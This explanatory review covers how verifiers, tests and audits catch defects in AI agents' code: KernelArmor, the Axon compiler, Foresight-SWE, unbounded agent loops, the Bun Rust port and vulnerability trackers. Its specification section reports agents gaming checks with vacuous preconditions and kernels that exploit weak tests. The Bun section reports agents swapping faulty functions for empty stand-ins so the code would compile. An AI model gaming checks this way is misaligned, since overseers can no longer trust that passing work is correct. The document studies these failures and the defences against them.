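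KernelArmor was more useful as feedback while an agent was still working. Claude Opus 4.8 optimised kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. Without KernelArmor, the final kernel was provably safe in 12 of the 77 runs. When each new best kernel had to pass KernelArmor, the final one was provably safe in all 77 runs and kept 99% of the speed gain. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, because only the KernelArmor runs included an instruction to make kernels safe on every accepted input. But KernelArmor also rejected faulty candidates, which the agent then fixed.

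The agent needed to be told what the verifier could check. At first, it avoided NVIDIA's matrix library because it wrongly assumed that KernelArmor couldn't check calls to it. On the two tasks affected, its kernels were only 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with about 20 times without KernelArmor. Adding one sentence to the prompt solved the problem. Checking took a median of 12 minutes per candidate and about an hour and a half per run.

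### A verified compiler with faulty output

Language models also write proofs for ordinary software. AutoVerus uses them to write annotations for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and dafny-annotator does the same for Dafny. Chatterjee and colleagues cite both as forerunners of KernelArmor.

Compilers are well suited to proof because their specification is clear. The compiled program must behave like the source program. Claude wrote both the Axon compiler and a Lean proof that it meets this specification. Even so, when Rinard tested Axon in July 2026, most of the first random assembly programs exposed a defect.

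The proof was valid, but the defects were in code it did not cover. It covers the steps from a program in Lean's internal form to assembly instructions in the same form. An unproved printer then converts those instructions to text. For some instructions, the printer always printed register 0, whichever register the instruction was meant to use.

Other defects were in the model of the processor. The real processor divides a shift distance by 64 and uses only the remainder, so a shift by 65 places moves the bits by one place. The model didn't account for this, and it reversed the order of negative floating-point numbers. A proof that relies on errors like these can be logically correct and still wrong about the real machine, so LARK's comparison of each operation with a GPU is important.

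The part of Axon that reads source code had never been used with the part that prints it. Rinard generated 13.77 million programs, printed them and tried to read them back. Every attempt failed because the two parts handled variable declarations differently.

The proved parts worked as intended. Axon's optimisations are not themselves proved correct, but each must supply a certificate, which a proved checker accepts or rejects. One optimisation put two values in the same register, so the first would have been lost. The checker rejected it, and Axon continued without that optimisation.

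CompCert, a human-written verified C compiler, has also had defects in its unproved parts. When code has a proof, tests are therefore most useful for the parts that connect the proof to the outside world, such as parsers, printers and models of hardware.

### Wrong and weak specifications

Agents can exploit a weak specification much as they exploit weak tests. KernelBench accepts a kernel if its outputs match PyTorch's on a finite set of inputs, and some generated kernels pass by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. In one analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite, excluding the affected tasks reduced the reported average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

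A proof for all inputs rules out code that works only on the tested inputs, but an agent that also writes the specification can choose one that is easy to prove. It can also add a precondition that no input meets, such as `requires n > 5 && n < 3`, so that every program satisfies the specification. Audits of Lean benchmarks have found vacuous theorems of this kind, as well as theorems that state a simpler problem than the original.

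LARK avoids this by generating the statement from the task instead of letting the agent write it, and by proving that, for every input, some starting state meets the preconditions. ProofWright and KernelArmor let the agent propose preconditions, so someone needs to check that these don't exclude inputs that matter. KernelArmor also checks that the agent adds only annotations, by removing them and comparing the remaining code with the original byte for byte.

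Specifications can also be wrong by accident. ProofWright's paper includes a kernel for ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One correct formula is (x + |x|) / 2. ProofWright proved in another proof assistant, Rocq, that this formula is right, and a language model then turned it into a condition for VerCors to check. In the paper, that condition reads

```text
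output == input + fabsf(input) / 2
```

The specification is missing brackets, so an input of 2 gives 3 instead of 2. The kernel contains the same mistake and therefore meets the specification. One ordinary test with an input of 2 would expose the error. The missing brackets may be a misprint, since Chatterjee and colleagues report checking the specification's conditions by hand.

Supporters of proof reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the code, and that people need to review it only once. This argument is strong for kernels, because a matrix product takes one line of PyTorch, compared with 300 lines of PTX, and the same specification works for every later version of the kernel. But LARK also needs a Lean version of the PyTorch line, and people need to review that too. Agents help to write the Lean version, and LARK tests it on random inputs. A mistake in it would affect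 every kernel for that task, so it deserves more careful testing than any single kernel.

The argument for proofs is weaker for much ordinary software. A complete specification of `boxes` is no shorter than the expression `(n + 1) // 2`. Kimi-K3's settings importer could be proved to return the right values and still create files on the server, unless the specification ruled that out. The agents working on LocalAI could not have learned from a proof which files a client may read, because nobody had stated the rule.

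A simple precaution is to test the specification itself on a few cases with known answers before attempting a proof. For seven items, the `ensures` line in `Boxes` accepts 4 and rejects 3 and 5. The weaker version also accepts 5, so it is too weak.

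## Defects found after the code was merged or released

Most software ships without a proof of correctness. It passes its tests and perhaps a review, and then users find some of the remaining faults. Their bug reports are the most direct evidence of what the tests missed, but the reports rarely show whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

### Defects that surfaced months later

A contributor to Pytest, a Python testing tool, changed how it recognises a virtual environment, which is a folder with its own copy of Python and packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. It passed the tests and a review, but the package manager conda doesn't create that file. Within 23 days, users had reported that Pytest was collecting test files from their installed packages. A second change fixed this two days later.

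In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE from 212 such pairs of changes in 35 open-source projects. The median time between the two changes was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years.

The defects come from past changes to the projects. The researchers later gave each agent the original task with no hint of the defect. They then ran the tests for that task and the tests that developers had added when they fixed the defect.

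The researchers found the pairs by looking for comments that named an earlier change, with phrases such as "introduced in", and by tracing the lines that each fix altered back to the change that wrote them. The last change to a line may not be the one that broke it, so a language model checked these traces. The model also removed fixes that nobody could have foreseen, such as those made because a maintainer changed their mind about policy.

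Five of the eleven models also tried a second task, which was to repair the defect after reading a description of it:

| Model | Solved the original task | Solved it and avoided the later defect | Repaired the defect when told of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 94.8% |
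| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| Average of these five | 74.5% | 19.9% | 91.2% |
| Average of all eleven | 60.7% | 14.8% | – |

Across all eleven models, about three-quarters of the solutions that passed the original tests failed at least one test for the later defect. A similar share of working solutions were vulnerable in LSCBench. As in LSCBench, an earlier developer made a mistake on every task, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary tasks. A few solutions may also have failed because developers wrote the tests for a newer version of the project.

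The 91.2% comes from an easier task, in which the agents started from a later version that already had the requested feature. The median fix changed 15 lines, compared with 99 for the original task. Even so, the result shows that the agents could usually write the fix and that their main difficulty was noticing that the code needed one.

All eleven models failed one task that needed only a one-line fix. A library let users supply a function that adjusts the fields of a class, and the task was to run this function before checking the order of the fields. In outline, the faulty code does this:

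```python
fields = adjust(declared_fields)
check_order(fields)
build_class(fields)
```

The code works if `adjust` returns a list, but many users supplied a generator, which Python can read only once. `check_order` reads all the fields, leaving none for `build_class`. The fix stores the fields in a tuple first, with `fields = tuple(adjust(declared_fields))`.

In 129 of the 212 pairs, the defect produced a wrong result without raising an error. Agents solved the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of these cases, compared with 18.5% of the cases that raised an error. When no error is raised, running the code doesn't reveal the defect to an agent unless one of its tests checks the affected result.

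Patel and colleagues also asked agents to consider edge cases that the task didn't mention. The share of tasks solved without the later defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.5% for Claude Opus 5. Each model's overall solve rate fell by only about 2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on both measures.

A review after the agent had finished helped all three models avoid defects, but it also broke working code. With the review, Claude Opus 5 avoided the defect in 35.8% of tasks, while the share of original tasks it solved fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. An agent should therefore rerun its tests after a review, although they may not cover what the review broke.

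### Agents that can loop without end

A July 2026 audit by Hou and colleagues looked for endless loops in software that runs agents. It doesn't establish whether agents wrote that software. One of its examples, from an NVIDIA project for building virtual assistants, works roughly like this:

```python
while True:
    reply = model(messages)
    if reply.has_text or reply.has_tool_call:
        return reply
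    messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
```

In a test with a working model, the loop usually stops after a call or two. If the model keeps returning empty replies, the program keeps calling it, and the list of messages grows each time.

Whether this loop stops depends on the model. If the program limited it to five attempts, a test could use a fake model that always returns an empty reply and check that the loop stops after the fifth.

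The audit used a static analyser, IAL-Scan, on 6,549 Python projects with 33 million lines of code. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits from the code.
2. It adds connections that an agent framework makes at run time, such as passing a tool's result back to the model.
3. It looks for cycles that repeatedly make a costly call or add to stored data.
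4. It discards a cycle if an effective limit covers the whole of it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

This left 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74, and two researchers confirmed 68 of these by reading the code. The other six had limits that the tool had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The 68 failures were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total:

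| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Calls to tools | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Delegation to another agent, or evaluation of its work | 5 |

All 68 cases lacked a limit that covered the whole loop. In 28, a tool's result controlled the retries, and in 26, the model's output decided when to stop. Sixty-five could lead to large bills for model calls, and 19 could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

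These 68 cases are faults in the code's structure, and Hou and colleagues did not observe each one causing a hang. Some of the loops may never run for long in practice. IAL-Scan also missed seven failures that the researchers found by checking warnings from Codex and from a plain language model.

Codex was worse than IAL-Scan at detecting this fault, even when told to look for it specifically. On the 264 projects with candidates, it found 50 of the 68 failures, used about 34 times as many tokens, and hit a time or error limit on 75 projects.

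### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and includes tools for building and testing it. In May 2026, Claude agents supervised by one engineer translated Bun from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what the agents' tests missed. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

Sumner used Bun's existing test suite to decide when the port was ready. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. He merged the port after checking that the tests were really running and that the whole suite passed on all six platforms. On Debian Linux alone, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. The agents did not skip or delete any of the tests.

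Other Claude agents reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning. Before one change was merged, a reviewer caught that the code compiled but would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, and then freed it again.

When told to make every part of the program compile, the agents also took a shortcut that the feedback allowed, replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

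By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. Sumner reports that all 19 have been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One looked roughly like this in Rust:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(&name) == expected);
```

A line in the Zig version always calls `add_file`. Rust removes the similar line, including the call, from release builds. This broke live reloading in some React projects, even though debug builds worked. A test can catch this only if it runs on the build that users receive.

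Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that the agents had left where the Zig code used 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that reached the new limit. A test would expose this only if it used a very large project or checked the limit directly.

The tests also passed while the code contained thousands of comments marking unfinished or doubtful work. Sumner's *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), a change merged on June 5, went through 2,327 of them. Many were out of date, but some described real bugs. An agent could search for such comments after the tests pass, before it treats the work as finished.

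Fuzzers ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. According to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), developers also patched 36 security issues in the week of the merge. It's unclear how many of these the port introduced and how many it inherited from the Zig version.

The Zig version also had many bugs. Its developers ran a memory-error detector on every commit and fuzzed it continuously, but its last release still included fixes for memory leaks, crashes and a race condition. According to Sumner, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were present in that release. In one test, 2,000 builds in a single process used 6,745 MB of memory with the Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version.

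Prisma, a company that runs Bun in production, saw a similar improvement. One script's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the new one. The old version's database connection pool also deadlocked after a pause, while the new version recovered.

Much of the improvement comes from Rust, which releases most memory automatically. The port is therefore poor evidence about whether agents or people write more reliable code. But it shows that more than a million assertions can miss 19 regressions. Bun has since released the port in version 1.4.

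### Public cases in agents' code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities in which an AI tool appears to have written the faulty code. Several are in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can use through chat services. In two versions from February 2026, an owner could restrict access to a list of approved users, but OpenClaw let other people in if the list was empty. The tracker attributes this code to Claude Code.

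A test with one approved user and one stranger would pass because the list of approved users isn't empty. Testing with an empty list would expose the flaw if someone had decided that an empty list means nobody is approved, rather than everybody.

Another entry, attributed to the coding agent Devin, is a flaw in the PDF library PDFME, which decompressed data without an adequate limit. A small malicious file could expand until it used up the computer's memory. Tests with ordinary PDFs would not reveal this.

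*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) gives two examples involving GitHub Copilot. In the networking tool hysteria2, Copilot introduced a risk that an attacker could run commands, and a later Copilot-assisted change removed it. In the camera library librealsense, Copilot used undefined variables, which caused an error at run time. Running the affected lines would have exposed this second fault.

Clear cases of hangs and data races are harder to find. Neither appears in the tracker's ten most recent entries or in the regressions that Sumner describes in detail. Bun's developers have since fixed a hang in connections through a proxy and an unsafe memory access between threads, but either fault could have come from the Zig version.

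Agents may write hangs and races more often than the tracker shows. The tracker covers only security advisories, and a hang usually gets one only if an attacker can trigger it. A race may also disappear when somebody tries to reproduce it, which makes it hard to trace to the change that caused it.

Some failures lie outside the program's code. On March 31, 2026, a security researcher noticed that a release of Claude Code included a file containing its full source code, about 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* (2026) presents this as a failure of AI-written software because the product's lead developer had credited Claude Code with all of their own contributions, though that credit doesn't establish who made the packaging mistake. Tests of the program would have passed with or without the file, but checking the package's contents would have caught the mistake.

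### How researchers count vulnerabilities in AI-written code

By March 24, 2026, the Georgia Tech tracker had found 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools, after scanning 46,831 security advisories from the previous eleven months. It rated 43 of them high or critical. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the tracker attributes a vulnerability:

1. It finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project.
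2. It traces the lines that the fix changed back to the commits that last wrote them.
3. It checks those commits for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author.
4. A language model judges whether the commit really introduced the vulnerability.

The tracker misses AI-written code when the tool leaves no sign of its use or a developer removes that sign. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be mostly AI-written, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true total is 5 to 10 times the confirmed count, or 390 to 780 for the later count. That range depends on how typical those projects are.

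*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats a co-author line naming an agent as evidence that the agent took part in the commit, and a file of instructions for agents as evidence only that the project is set up for them. Even in a commit with such a co-author line, a person may have written the faulty part.

Tools that add their name to their work will also appear more often in a table of vulnerabilities by tool than tools that don't, so the table can't show which tool is safest.

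The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Agents' code may have become more error-prone, or agents may have written more of it. People were also looking harder for vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the general rise in published vulnerabilities to cleared backlogs and to closer scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined before.

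### Rates, comparisons and unnoticed faults

The Georgia Tech tracker found a fix for 24% of its advisories, or about 11,200, and linked 78 of those (0.7%) to AI tools. That count can't show how often agents introduce vulnerabilities without a count of how much code they wrote, and a figure from another study may not be a reliable substitute. For example, *LLMVul* (2026) found signs of AI tools in 7,018 of about 321,000 commits, or 2.2%. Comparing the two percentages would suggest that AI-assisted commits cause only about a third of the vulnerabilities expected from their share of commits.

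That conclusion would be wrong because the two studies searched different projects, and many vulnerabilities published in 2025 were in code written before agents were common. New code also looks safer than old code partly because people have had less time to find its faults. Even ordinary defects in Foresight-SWE took a median of 88 days to be fixed.

A better approach is to choose the software first and then search all of it for defects. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collects applications built largely by AI and has several agents audit them. This gives a defect rate for those applications, but showing that agents do worse than people would also require auditing a similar set of human-written applications in the same way.

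*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes existing security evidence as fragmented, with only small comparisons between human and AI code. *VibeGuard* cites a figure from the code-review company CodeRabbit that AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. An issue found in review may never cause a failure, so the figure doesn't show how the two kinds of code perform after release.

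No record includes faults that nobody has noticed. Users may put up with a slow page or restart a program that leaks memory, and few people would report that a merged performance fix made no difference. The data race in llm.c didn't change the program's output, so users had nothing to report.
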